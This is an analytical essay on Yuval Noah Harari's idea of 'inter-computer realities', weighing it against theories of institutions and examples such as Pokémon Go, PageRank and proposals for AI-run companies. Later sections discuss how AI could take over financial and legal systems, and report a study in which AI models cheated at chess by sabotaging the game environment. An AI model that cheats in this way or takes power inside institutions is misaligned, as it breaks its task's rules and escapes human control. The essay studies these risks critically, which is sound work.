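# Harari's "inter-computer realities": can computers create shared realities as humans created money, gods and nations?

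## The starting point: how shared stories create money, gods and nations

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the term "inter-computer reality" for something that exists because many computers exchange information about it. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that computers can create such things within their own networks, much as people created money, gods and nations, and that the results may become as powerful and as dangerous as human myths. One of his examples is a web page's search rank, which is its position in a search engine's results.

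Harari based his argument on a theory of human institutions that he had been developing since 2011. Critics had objected to the theory long before he applied it to computers.

### Three levels of reality

Harari divides what exists into three levels. Objective reality, such as a rock, exists whether or not anyone believes in it. Subjective reality, such as pain, exists only in the mind of the person who feels it. Intersubjective reality, which includes laws, gods, nations, corporations and currencies, exists because many people share a story about it. It depends on belief, but not on any particular person's belief. *A constructive critique of Sapiens and Homo Deus*, a reader's essay, illustrates this with money, which would vanish if everyone stopped believing in it but would lose only a little value if one person did.

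Harari holds that laws, gods and currencies did not exist until people exchanged information about them. In a passage in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book, he writes that "the exchange of information creates these things". By contrast, people usually think of information as describing something that already exists, the way a geologist's report describes a rock, accurately or not.

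Suppose a government announces that certain slips of paper are money. Shopkeepers hear the announcement and expect their suppliers to have heard it too, so they accept the slips as payment. Customers notice and begin to save them. The slips become money only as the news spreads and people act on it. In the IMF interview *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), Harari says a stranger will hand over bread for a worthless piece of paper as long as both parties believe the same story, but "when people stop believing in the story, everything collapses".

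A widespread belief can change behaviour without creating anything on the third level. Harari points out that for thousands of years people have consulted astrologers about what to study and whom to marry. A couple who marry because of a horoscope create a marriage, but they do not make the stars govern marriages. The thesis therefore covers only things that people make real by accepting them, and Harari does not always keep to that limit.

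Harari set out the idea before *Nexus*. In *Sapiens* (2011 in Hebrew, 2014 in English), he argued that only humans can talk about "things that do not exist at all", and that common myths let them cooperate flexibly in large numbers. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he added that we can test whether an entity is real by asking whether it can suffer. A wounded soldier passes this test, but a bank or a euro does not. An essay in the magazine New Politics notes that rocks and rivers also fail, although *Homo Deus* lists them as objective entities. The essay attacks Harari's general outlook and predates his claim about computers. It also quotes a more careful line from *Sapiens*, where laws, money, gods and nations "exist in a different way" from radioactivity.

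*Nexus* adds information networks to Harari's theory of shared stories. Zukerfeld (2024), in *La implícita teoría social de Harari y cinco tesis sobre la IA*, a review from Argentina, identifies two new claims. The first is that stories can spread and become shared only through information networks, so human power depends on how people build those networks. The second is that the dangers humanity now faces come from the form the networks have taken. This focus on networks makes it possible to ask what happens when some of their members are not human.

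### From bands to tribes to archives

Harari starts his historical account with the claim that humans cannot form lasting intimate bonds with more than a few hundred individuals. Chimpanzee communities usually have 20 to 60 members and rarely 150 to 200, and the bands of Neanderthals and archaic *Homo sapiens* apparently had a few dozen members and seldom cooperated with one another. About seventy thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* bands began to trade, share artistic traditions and spread rapidly out of Africa. Harari attributes the change to new brain structures and linguistic abilities, which let people tell fictional stories, believe them and be deeply moved by them.

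Shared stories connect people through what Harari calls a human-to-story chain. A thousand people need 499,500 relationships to all know one another, but only a thousand links to all know the same story, and each newcomer adds one more link. Bands that shared stories about ancestors, totem animals and guardian spirits could therefore form a tribe of hundreds or thousands. Harari sees the same structure in the Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, and in a global trade network, where stories about currencies, corporations and brands connect about 8 billion people.

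The evidence for the early part of this account is indirect. Trade goods and art suggest that strangers cooperated, but they don't show whether shared fictions were the cause. In *A Response to Yuval*, a review of *Sapiens*, the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike (2017) uses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experiments to suggest a different basis for cooperation. Human infants in those experiments began to cooperate at about 12 months, and before they could speak they understood that people play a game in a certain way, which chimpanzees did not. If Tomasello is right, children have a sense of rules before they understand myths, and that sense might explain much of the cooperation that Harari attributes to stories.

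Writing then moved some shared realities from people's heads into documents. Harari's example is the ownership of a field. In a community without documents, owning a field meant that the neighbours agreed it was yours and did not build a hut on it, graze their animals there or pick its fruit without asking. Ownership lasted as long as people kept saying and signalling this to one another. It was also local, because no king or minister could remember who owned each field in hundreds of distant villages.

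Once there is a written register, the owner is the person named in it, and an official who has never seen the village can look up the name. If the neighbours remember a different owner, the register may well prevail. Ownership still depends on shared acceptance, but people now need to accept only that the register settles who owns what, without having a view about this particular field. The field can therefore have an owner whom nobody alive could name from memory.

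Hallpike disputes the larger role that *Sapiens* gave to such records. Harari wrote there that large kingdoms needed to store a great deal of data to tax their subjects, and that human societies without writing stayed relatively small. Hallpike replies that precolonial Africa had many states, and even empires, that worked without writing. Their kings relied on local chiefs to organise tribute and often had large herds and estates of their own. His examples count against the idea that states require archives, but they don't affect the example of the field, which shows only what a record can do where people have one.

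### The objection that institutions are not fictions

Hallpike mainly objects to Harari's use of the word "fiction". He observes that nobody can see or touch the office of Prime Minister, only the person who holds it, and that explaining the office requires explaining parliament, cabinet government and the rule of law. These are all immaterial, but he argues that this does not make them fictions like Santa Claus. If it did, mathematics and science would be fictions too. He thinks Harari has confused the material with the real, and that the proper opposite of fiction is truth.

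In *Sapiens*, Harari compares the lawyers who founded the car maker Peugeot to sorcerers, who performed the right rituals over a piece of paper until a company appeared. Hallpike answers that Harari confuses beliefs with conventions. People who believe in spirits never agreed to do so, whereas a limited-liability company, like the British rule of driving on the left, is an arrangement that people adopted for a purpose.

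The distinction is sound, though Hallpike draws it too narrowly when he says that every convention comes from a conscious collective decision. In the broader sense, a convention is a regularity that each member of a group follows because the others do, and it can arise without such a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes a family of theories, going back to the philosopher David Lewis, that treat institutions as coordination equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody has reason to abandon while everyone else keeps to them. For example, a driver in Britain can keep left because other drivers do, without believing a story or anything false.

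The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of what such things are if they are not fictions. Searle (1995) set out to explain how people construct "an objective social reality". He uses "objective" differently from Harari, to mean that whether a given note is money is a matter of fact, not taste, even though money depends on people to exist. He separates brute facts, which hold independently of human institutions, from institutional facts, which hold because people accept a rule. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), an exchange about Searle's book of the same name, gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one.

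Searle gives institutional facts the form "X counts as Y in context C". Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that X is the natural object, Y is what the institution makes of it, and C is the setting in which it has that role. In their example, Joe Biden counted as president of the United States when they wrote. For a banknote, X is a piece of printed paper, Y is money, and C is the economy in which people accept the issuer's notes. No physical feature of the note makes it a means of payment. In Searle's theory, as *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* describes it, the note can serve as one because people collectively recognise it as money.

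On this account a banknote really is money, but only because people accept it. Forgery shows why "fiction" is the wrong word. A counterfeit that deceives every shopkeeper in a city is still not legal money, because the rule people accept covers only notes from a particular issuer, and the counterfeit did not come from that issuer. So people can all be mistaken about a single note, even though there would be no money without their acceptance.

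Barry Smith, Searle's opponent in the 2003 exchange, pointed out a problem with Searle's formula. Money in a bank account has no physical X, such as a piece of paper, for people to count as money. Searle conceded the point. If anything, this supports Harari's argument, since it allows a shared reality to exist with only records and the people who honour them.

Philosophers also disagree about how much acceptance involves. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala proposed to reduce rules of the form "X counts as Y" to plain instructions of the form "do X", and worked the reduction out for property. On this view, owning Harari's field would be a pattern in which the owner uses the land and the neighbours keep off. Searle rejects the reduction in *Status functions and institutional facts* because he thinks such theories never address the rights and duties that an institution brings. For example, a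 neighbour might keep off a field because of a fierce dog, but that would not make the dog's master the owner of the field.

### What Harari can answer

Harari's best reply is that "story" and "fiction" describe how such things exist and don't imply that they are false. Zukerfeld reads him this way, taking "fictitious" to mean that nothing objective backs the thing up. The line from *Sapiens* about existing "in a different way" supports this reading. So does the IMF interview, where Harari calls money "a story, a fiction" and immediately explains that he means it has no objective value. On this reading, he and Searle disagree about very little except vocabulary.

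Harari does not keep to his own definition of fiction. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels about *Nexus* in the magazine *Noema*, he says that most information is "fiction and fantasies, delusions, illusions and lies". He contrasts a truthful history of the Roman Empire, which takes years of Latin and archaeology, with a fictional one that anybody can make up. Fiction here plainly means the opposite of truth. The book's main argument also mixes the two senses. Harari writes that all human political systems are "based on fictions", and that keeping order through fictions is often easier than finding the truth. But if a fiction is only something that exists because people accept it, a constitution whose drafters openly say they wrote it does not conflict with the truth. Harari partly concedes this when he adds that some systems are open about their human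 origins and others are not.

Gods are the hardest case for the reply. People can keep using banknotes while knowing that they are money only because people accept them. Few worshippers could think of their god this way, and Harari himself observes that religions claim to be an objective and eternal truth. Shared acceptance can create a priesthood, a calendar of feasts and a duty to fast, but not a being who sends the rain. When Harari lists gods beside currencies, he treats the institution and the deity as one thing, but his account of how shared stories create things fits only the institution.

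Zukerfeld's own criticism is different and accepts most of this account. He credits Harari with an implicit theory of society, in which mythology supplies meaning and bureaucracy supplies order, and then asks why information networks take the form they do at a given time. Harari blames the algorithms of companies such as Meta for rewarding hatred because hatred holds attention. Zukerfeld asks why a company would set its algorithms to maximise attention, and answers that it does so to pursue profit. He says *Nexus* leaves this out because it never treats capitalism as a structure that shapes social relations. His criticism is directed at the book's social theory and its treatment of AI in general, and he does not discuss inter-computer realities. It is still relevant to them, because a theory of how shared acceptance keeps something in existence does not explain who set it up or who gains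 from it, and those questions arise for a network of company-owned machines as much as for a currency.

### What the claim about computers needs

Harari's claim about computers depends on one part of this theory, that shared acceptance can create real things with real effects. Searle built his account of institutions on the same idea. Hallpike, though scornful, does not deny it. He calls the limited-liability company a convention with a very useful social function, and he traces the legitimacy of early kings to descent and religion.

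The claim does not depend on the further idea that these things are fictions. Suppose the computers of several banks treat an entry in a common ledger as settling a debt. The entry has its effect because the machines act on it, and calling it a myth adds nothing to the explanation. Dropping the word also makes the comparison with human institutions easier to defend, because one then has to show only that computers can accept something in the relevant sense, not that they can believe a story or be moved by one. Machines may qualify easily if a stable pattern of mutually adjusted behaviour is enough for acceptance, as the equilibrium theories suggest, but the test is much harder if acceptance means recognising rights and duties, as Searle holds.

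## From minds to machines: Pokémon Go and Google's search rankings

Harari makes his claim about computers in chapter 8 of *Nexus*, "Fallible: The Network Is Often Wrong", while discussing where large organisations get their ultimate goals. He argues that bureaucracies have always taken these goals from mythology. Nazi administrators could follow a respectable moral philosophy and still murder millions, because they started from a racist myth. He thinks something similar might happen to computers, but immediately raises an objection to the idea.

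### The objection and Harari's answer

Computers are not conscious, so they cannot believe in a myth. In *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari asks, "As long as they lack subjectivity, how can they hold intersubjective beliefs?" He answers that many computers communicating with one another can still create realities "analogous to" the ones that networks of humans produce.

Harari begins with a single-player computer game, in which a rock consists of bits inside one computer. When several people explore the same virtual landscape on different machines, the rock consists of bits in several computers. He then argues that such things can influence the world outside the machines, as money and gods do, and gives Pokémon Go and a website's rank in a Google search as examples. He compares both with the holiness of Jerusalem.

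The fact that information is held in several computers rather than one proves little by itself. A weather forecast can be copied to a thousand servers, but the storm does not depend on them. An inter-computer reality, like a currency, has to be something that would not exist without the exchange of information. Harari's answer therefore works only if that exchange is what created human institutions, and belief was just the form it took in humans.

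### A code that nobody designed

Earlier in the book, Harari introduces what he calls computer-to-computer chains, links in an information network that run between machines without a human. One of his examples is an experiment at Google Brain, then an AI research group at Google. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three neural networks named Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice received a random 16-bit message and a secret key, and turned them into 16 numbers. Bob received the numbers and the key and tried to recover the message. Eve received only the numbers.

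The training pushed Alice and Bob towards a code that Bob could read accurately but Eve could only guess at, getting about 8 of the 16 bits wrong. The researchers did not prescribe a method. In one successful run, Eve gradually learned to read the first code that Alice and Bob found. Alice and Bob countered Eve's progress around step 10,000 and had effectively reached the goal by step 15,000.

Six of the twenty runs failed outright. For the other fourteen, the researchers trained new versions of Eve from scratch to attack the finished code. Ten runs met their standard of success, which required Eve to get at least 6 bits wrong on average, so even a successful code could leak a little information. Most runs also failed in a harder version of the task, where Alice had only a public key.

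Alice and Bob ended up sharing a code that no person had designed. But people chose the goal, supplied the key and trained the two networks as a pair, and the code affected nothing outside the experiment. Harari's examples in chapter 8 have many effects on the outside world, but they also involve many more people.

### Pokémon Go

The American company Niantic launched Pokémon Go in July 2016. Players try to catch one of each type of cartoon creature, called Pokémon. Niantic's servers record each creature's type, its coordinates and how long it will stay there. A player's phone works out its position by satellite, receives the records for the area and draws the creature on a map or over the camera's view of the street. Harari went hunting for Pokémon with his nephew Matan but had no smartphone, so he saw only houses, trees, cats and pigeons. They met two other children who were after the same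 Pokémon as Matan.

The game got people to walk more. Althoff, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity*, studied American owners of a Microsoft fitness wristband who had agreed to let the company link their wristband data to their online activity. They identified players by web searches that only a player was likely to make, and compared each player's steps in the 30 days before and after the first such search. The 792 players with enough data walked 192 more steps a day on average, an increase of about 3%, while a control group of other wristband owners walked 50 fewer. The 50 players who had made at least ten such searches added 1,473 steps a day, or 26%. These were the keenest players in a sample that was almost entirely male, so the larger figure is a poor estimate of the game's effect on the average person.

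Other studies have mostly had similar results. *Pokémon GO and Physical Activity in Asia* used distances recorded by phones to track 210 players in Hong Kong from 14 days before they installed the game to 21 days after. They walked and ran 18.1% further after installing it, though the study estimated that the effect would vanish after 24 days. In *Effects of Pokémon GO on Physical Activity and Psychological and Social Outcomes*, a systematic review, 19 of the 27 studies of physical activity found a positive effect.

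The game also seems to have caused car crashes. Players catch Pokémon by throwing virtual balls, which they can restock for free within about 50 metres of places called PokéStops, many of them near roads. In *Death by Pokémon GO*, Faccio and McConnell used nearly 12,000 police accident reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to compare the change in crashes near PokéStops after the launch with the change elsewhere in the county. They attributed 134 extra crashes to the game over 148 days, which was 47% of the county's total increase, along with 31 injuries and two deaths.

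More people might have driven to these places and parked before playing. To check, Faccio and McConnell looked at Gyms, where players' Pokémon fight battles that last several minutes, so a driver could hardly finish one while passing. Crashes rose significantly more near PokéStops than near Gyms, which suggests that people were playing while driving. The evidence comes from one county with a large university, and the police reports did not show which drivers had been playing, but the comparison makes a coincidence less likely.

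These findings support Harari's point that something stored in computers can change what happens in the street. They also suggest that much of the game's power came from its players. In the wristband study, steps began to fall again after three or four weeks. Faccio and McConnell cite figures of 24.7 million daily users in July 2016 and only 9.5 million that autumn. The servers kept sending creatures to phones, but fewer people cared about catching them.

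### The comparison with Jerusalem

Harari had been telling the story of the hunt since 2017, well before he wrote about inter-computer realities. In an early version, his nephew got into a minor fight with other children who wanted the same invisible creatures, which reminded Harari of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He saw only stones, but Jews, Christians and Muslims saw a holy city and were willing to kill for it. *Nexus* repeats the comparison, likening the creature to the Holy Rock under the Dome of the Rock.

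Harari originally drew a different lesson from the Pokémon hunt. In a 2017 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher quotes Harari's conclusion at the time that "the real action always takes place inside the human brain". On that view, the phone displays a creature and the player's mind gives it importance. In *Nexus*, Harari uses the same hunt to illustrate things that exist in a network of computers. He can hold both views, since a Pokémon can exist on servers and matter only to people. But if so, the game is a poor example of machines replacing human belief.

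Alan Jacobs objected to the comparison in The New Atlantis. He summed up Harari's picture of Jerusalem as "Just stones! No history, no labor, no culture, no generations of living people", and accused him of "Onlyism", the habit of declaring that a thing is only its simplest ingredients. Jacobs wrote before *Nexus* appeared, and he was attacking Harari's general outlook, including his view of the self. He does not show that a stone's holiness is a physical property, so his objection does not refute Harari's basic point.

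His complaint exposes a difference that matters for the claim about computers. Jerusalem is holy to people because of centuries of prayer, pilgrimage, law and family memory, which no single institution controls. The Romans destroyed the Jewish Temple in 70 CE, and Jews have treated its site as holy ever since. A Pokémon, by contrast, depends on one company's servers. It also need not be scarce, because one player's catch does not normally remove a wild Pokémon from other players' phones. Niantic can therefore give every child a copy of the same creature, which is impossible with a holy rock that two peoples claim.

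### How a page gets its rank

Search rank is a more serious example. Harari points out that a restaurant or news outlet has a lot at stake in whether Google lists its site first or fifty pages down. He describes the rank as an inter-computer reality that exists in the billions of networked computers that make up the internet.

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, published their original method, PageRank, in 1998. It treats a link from one page to another as a kind of recommendation, and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that have a high score themselves. In the version where all the scores add up to 1, the formula is:

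PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p

Here PR(p) is the score of page p, N is the total number of pages, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the probability that an imaginary person browsing at random follows a link on the current page at each step. Otherwise, the person jumps to a page picked at random from all N. A page's score is the share of time the person spends on it in the long run.

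Suppose there are only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page gets 0.15/3 = 0.05 from the random jumps. A also receives 0.85 times C's whole score, because C has no other links, while B receives 0.85 times half of A's score. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts by giving each page 1/3 and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. Now suppose that the owner of B adds a link to A:

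| Page | Score at first | Score after B also links to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.234 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.333 |

Page B used to pass all of its ranking score to C and now divides it between C and A. A overtakes C to rank first, although nobody has changed the information on any of the three pages about its subject. A's position depends on its relations with the other pages, so its owner could not discover it by studying A alone.

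A PageRank score is only one factor in search rank, which also depends on the user's query. Google still lists PageRank among its core ranking systems in its public guide, but says the method has changed a great deal. Other systems interpret the meaning of a query, favour recent pages where freshness matters, and filter out spam. Witnesses in the US government's antitrust case against Google described another, Navboost, which uses records of what earlier users clicked. Google does not publish the full formula or the weight of each part.

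### Closer to a register than to a myth

A Pokémon exists only through exchanged information, because without the servers' records and the phones that display them there would be nothing to catch. Search rank is less clear. It partly measures things that exist anyway, such as links and clicks. But a rival search engine could use the same links to produce a different order, and Google's order exists only because Google's computers calculate it and send it to users.

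Pokémon Go and Google's search rankings both guide behaviour. The studies of walking and crashes show this for the game. For search, Bing Pan and colleagues reported an eye-tracking experiment in 2007 in which students favoured links near the top of Google's results even when the researchers had secretly rearranged them. Website owners also work hard to rise in the rankings. Harari mentions people who use bots (automated programs) to generate fake traffic, which they would have no reason to do if rank had no consequences.

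The comparison with human myths is weakest when the institution behind a shared reality withdraws. Money can sometimes survive the loss of its issuer. Somali shillings, for example, kept circulating after the country's government and central bank collapsed in 1991. A Pokémon would survive the departure of any one player, and Google's rankings would survive the loss of almost any website, but neither would survive without the company that runs it. These companies can also change the rules at will. CGTN's *Pokémon GO and drive caused millions in damages in one county* reports that an update in November 2016 stopped players from using PokéStops when their phones were moving faster than 30 miles per hour.

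Both cases therefore resemble an official register, such as a land register, more than a religion, because one organisation keeps the record and many people act on it. Such a record can still be real and powerful, but part of the power Harari attributes to the network then belongs to the organisation that keeps the record.

These networks also depend heavily on people, who play the game, write many of the links and make the clicks that Google's systems count. Harari places bitcoin midway between intersubjective and inter-computer because its value still depends partly on human beliefs. By that standard, Pokémon and search rank are midway too. The code that Alice and Bob shared comes closer to a purely inter-computer reality, but it lacked the influence that makes the other two examples interesting.

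### Whether anything has to believe

Harari's answer to his own objection would be stronger if human institutions did not need belief in a story either. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives some support for this. If a telephone call is cut off, one person should ring back and the other should wait, but it hardly matters who does which. Once people expect the original caller to ring back, everyone has a reason to follow that rule, and for Lewis this makes it a convention.

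The people in this example don't believe a myth, but they do have expectations and preferences, which Lewis says must be common knowledge in the group. Taken literally, his definition might still exclude computers, but later theorists relaxed it. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that very simple learners, which only repeat what worked before, can settle on a shared system of signals.

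Alice and Bob fit this looser idea fairly well. Abadi and Andersen point out that a simple code could combine each bit of the message with one bit of the key, and that any pairing of the bits would work equally well as long as both networks used the same one. The networks found more complicated codes, but those had to match too. Neither network needed an expectation about the other, because the training procedure adjusted both until their codes matched.

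Francesco Guala's *Understanding Institutions* (2016) describes institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people have reason to keep as long as others do. A rule that everyone ignores is therefore not an institution, even if it is written down. Guala writes about human societies, but his definition does not obviously require consciousness, since a computer can store a rule and its programmed objective can make following that rule its best option.

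Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *The Post-Turing Condition*. They argue that meaning requires social relations between subjects who attend to the same object and can go on disagreeing about it. AI agents might one day compare their representations of an object, settle what they are referring to and act together, but in their view this would only be "meaning-like coordination". The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments and does not discuss Harari.

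They would reject the idea that machines could share a meaning in the way worshippers share a holy place. But they agree with Harari about much of the danger, because they fear that agents could settle among themselves how to interpret the world and leave people out. If they are right, agents that share no beliefs could still do harm by coordinating. They propose that designers build agents whose agreements remain incomplete until people have a chance to dispute them.

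Belief and social relations matter more when an institution creates duties, which Searle regards as essential. If several banks settle debts through a common ledger and one stops honouring the entries, the other banks' programs could adjust or stop trading. A complaint that the bank has broken its word makes sense because people made a contract that a court can enforce. The programs can keep the arrangement going without believing anything, but the banks are still obliged to honour it.

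## The argument that shared realities would give AI power

Harari worries about inter-computer realities because he thinks shared realities are what made humans powerful in the first place. His argument has four steps:

1. Humans came to dominate the planet because only they could create entities such as corporations, currencies and gods, and use them to organise cooperation on a large scale.
2. Computers may acquire "comparable abilities".
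3. Law, finance and religion run on words and records, which computers handle well.
4. AI could therefore gain power inside these systems without a body or an army.

The first step is a claim about history, and the second is a forecast. The third describes how these systems already work, though it fits law and finance better than religion, which also involves ritual and bodily experience. The fourth is the forecast Harari draws from the other three.

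His best illustration of the first step is the atom bomb. He told Gardels that even the most brilliant physicist cannot build one alone, because she needs miners, engineers and farmers, and that getting millions of strangers to work on one project takes a shared ideology. The example suggests that shared stories are necessary for this kind of power but not sufficient, because a state that ignored physics could not build a bomb. Computers would also have to gain power in a world where people already run the courts, banks and armies, whereas humans built their institutions without a rival.

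### The lawyer in the savannah

Harari thinks an AI could take over without building its own factories and robots if people put it into existing systems, and that films such as *The Terminator* have misled people about this. He gives the example of the best lawyer in the United States. Any lion or elephant would be stronger than this lawyer alone in the savannah, but inside the American legal system the lawyer is more powerful than all the world's lions put together, because he or she knows how to use a huge bureaucracy.

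This illustration supports the third and fourth steps but not the second. The lawyer relies entirely on institutions that other people created, and does not invent a currency or a god. An AI could gain power inside a bank in the same way, without any inter-computer reality. Harari therefore has two arguments, one about machines that use human institutions and one about machines that create their own, and the first is much easier to defend.

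Even the first has a gap between skill with words and authority. A lawyer's letter can lead to an eviction because a judge will back it and bailiffs will obey the judge. Someone with the same knowledge but no licence cannot represent a client in most courts, and a lawyer who abuses the position can lose it. An AI would likewise need people to give it some standing, such as control of an account or a signature that others honour.

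### Banks, bureaucrats and legal persons

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari argued that AI would take over everything made of words, including laws, books and religions. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that he also compared AIs to immigrants who enter a country virtually and may seek recognition as legal persons.

Harari returned to the savannah argument in a talk at the Milan Leadership Forum, published on 30 October. Neely (2026), in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, describes Harari's new example, a banker who cannot use an axe but can clear a forest by moving documents through the financial system. Harari called AI a "native bureaucrat" that can keep track of more documents than people who work in finance, law or the church.

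According to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Chilean report of his interview with The Economist, Harari agreed with Elon Musk that money would disappear within ten years and said AIs would take control of the financial system. TVN's *Yuval Harari advierte que la IA controlará el mundo* (2026) quotes him as saying that most people can no longer understand the economy because algorithms work too fast for the human mind. In 2024 he had told the IMF that the economy was moving from money towards the exchange of information, and cited Google, whose users give it information instead of money.

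However, speed and complexity do not give computers control. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to send American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up within an hour, faster than people could follow. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply, so people can stop the trading without following every trade.

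Legal personhood would most directly fill the gap in the argument. In a statement reproduced in HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, Harari defines it as a status that lets an entity own property, open bank accounts, sign contracts, make donations and sue. Corporations already have this status, but they "still have humans on their boards". He fears that millions of AIs could hold the same rights without human supervision, and he wants governments to refuse to grant them.

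The question became practical in June, when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal category of "non-human corporations" that could operate without human shareholders. In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian translation of his reply in the Financial Times, Harari (2026) objected that the threat of prison, which restrains human executives, would not restrain an AI. Milei had cited the Dutch East India Company as a model of legal innovation, but Harari pointed out that the company conquered and burned Jayakarta, now Jakarta, in 1619 and then ruled an empire for its shareholders' benefit. He warned that AI-run companies could end up ruling a country.

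Milei answered that courts already punish companies without jailing them. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports his argument that an AI that valued its survival would fear bankruptcy, confiscation and forced liquidation. He also thinks AI-run organisations may emerge even without legal recognition, and that recognising them would make them easier to regulate.

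Such penalties can fail to deter a company that has little to lose. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets can make $10 million by breaking the law, and a court will take everything it has if it is caught. If p is the chance of getting caught, the company can expect to gain 10(1 − p) − p million dollars, which is positive if p is below about 91%. The same is true of a small company run by people, but its directors can also go to prison. Harari is right that this difference matters. A legislature could reduce it by requiring AI-run companies to carry large insurance policies or by making the people who set them up liable.

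Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have already sided with Harari by banning legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes these bans but argues that they are premature.

Harari does not use the term "inter-computer" in his reply to Milei or his statement on personhood. He hardly needs it there, because a company is a legal person only if legislators and judges treat it as one, no matter who runs it. The older idea seems to survive in the Milan talk, where, according to Neely, he imagined AI institutions cooperating in ways that people may not be able to understand.

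### Wars and witch hunts

In *Nexus*, Harari sees two main dangers in inter-computer realities, the first of which is war. He quotes the Palestinian philosopher Sari Nusseibeh, who feared that Jews and Muslims with nuclear weapons might commit history's worst massacre "over a rock". Harari thinks people in this century might similarly fight over inter-computer entities.

He does not explain how such a war would start. Two rival payment networks, each backed by a government, might record different owners for the same port. If the governments fought over it, they would do so because people cared about the port or trusted their own network's record. Machines could start the war themselves only if people had also given them control of weapons.

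Harari's account of the second danger is better developed. In early modern Europe, interrogators tortured suspected witches until they confessed and named others. Officials treated each confession as new evidence, and writers compiled manuals that taught other interrogators what to look for. As people collected more information, they found more witches. Harari argues that computers could also "launch their own witch hunts", even though they use data and mathematics.

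Harari's example is a social credit system, which would give people points for their behaviour and could create a class of "low-credit" people. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* includes his general claim that a computer in such cases "thinks it has discovered some truth about humans" when it has imposed an order on them.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 10,000 people have loans, and each has a 4% chance of missing payments in a given year. The process then has five steps:

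1. A scoring system labels 1,000 of them "low-credit" because of something irrelevant to repayment, such as whom they spend time with.
2. Lenders read the label and charge these people much more interest.
3. The higher cost pushes their chance of missing payments up to 10%, so 100 of the 1,000 do. Among the other 9,000, 360 do, which is still 4%.
4. The system's developers train it on the new figures, in which low-credit people are two and a half times as likely to miss payments.
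5. Employers' and landlords' computers import the label as a fact about the person, and the people who carry it find it harder to get work or a home.

By the last step, the label resembles an inter-computer reality because it takes effect through many machines that exchange it. Persecution gave no one magical powers, so the witch-hunters' central belief remained false, but the belief that low-credit people are bad at repaying loans becomes true because lenders act on it. This makes the original mistake harder to notice.

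Harari's real examples mostly concern the data that people feed into a system. One database that researchers used to train face-recognition programs came mainly from online news photographs. Men appeared in 78% of its pictures and white people in 84%, and it had more than twice as many pictures of George W. Bush as of all Black women combined. He also describes a hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions that the boss's nephews make good employees. These cases show how a program can start with a distorted view of people, but they don't show that computers have built a shared reality from that view.

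### Harari's remedies

Harari thinks the problem is how to steer computers' creativity, not how to stop it. He expects inter-computer entities to be "the basis for future civilizations", just as human institutions made possible both the achievements and the crusades of past ones.

One of Harari's remedies is to train every algorithm, as its first lesson, to recognise that it might make mistakes. This would help with a program that had seen few photographs of Black women, since it could flag uncertain results, but it would not help much with the loans, where the system's prediction is accurate and the mistake is about the cause.

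Harari's other advice, that computers must take account of their own power and impact, fits that case better. Lenders could offer ordinary interest rates to 200 low-credit people chosen at random. If about eight missed payments, the same 4% as everyone else, the lenders would know that the higher rates caused the difference. Such a test costs money only if the low-credit label was right, but a lender that profits from the higher rates may have little reason to run it.

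That is why Harari also wants institutions that can correct errors. He cites the US Constitution, which includes a procedure for amending it. He proposes that surveillance systems leave people room to change, so that a low score could not follow someone for life. He also proposes that nobody gather all the information about citizens in one place. Since nobody can foresee every danger from AI, he puts most faith in "living institutions" that can identify threats as they arise. But he also asks how people could correct a computer mythology that they do not understand.

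### Who sets the goals

*Nexus: Power is information* (2025), a review in the magazine Barcelona Metròpolis, objects that Harari credits AI with agency it does not have. The reviewer argues that AI remains a tool, and that without people to give it goals it is as useful as a computer showing a screensaver. The review is responding to Harari's fear of AI-assisted dictatorship rather than to inter-computer realities, but the objection would apply to any claim that machines could seek power.

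Harari answers that people can choose a goal without choosing how a machine pursues it. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), an El País interview, he says a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but an armed drone with AI could decide which building to hit. Similarly, he told Gardels that social media companies asked their algorithms to increase engagement, but nobody instructed the algorithms to spread hatred.

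In his reply to Milei, Harari cites a study that supports him on this point. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, reported on AI models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek that played against a powerful chess program. According to Harari, the models often chose to cheat when they realised they would lose, and could turn the result in their favour by sabotaging the game environment.

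People gave the models their goal, as the reviewer would expect, but the models themselves decided to cheat. The study shows that a machine can break the rules in pursuit of someone else's goal. It does not show that the models wanted power, and it involved no shared institution. Cheating at chess harms nobody, but Harari asks readers to imagine an AI-run company behaving the same way in a real market.

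### Who owns the machines

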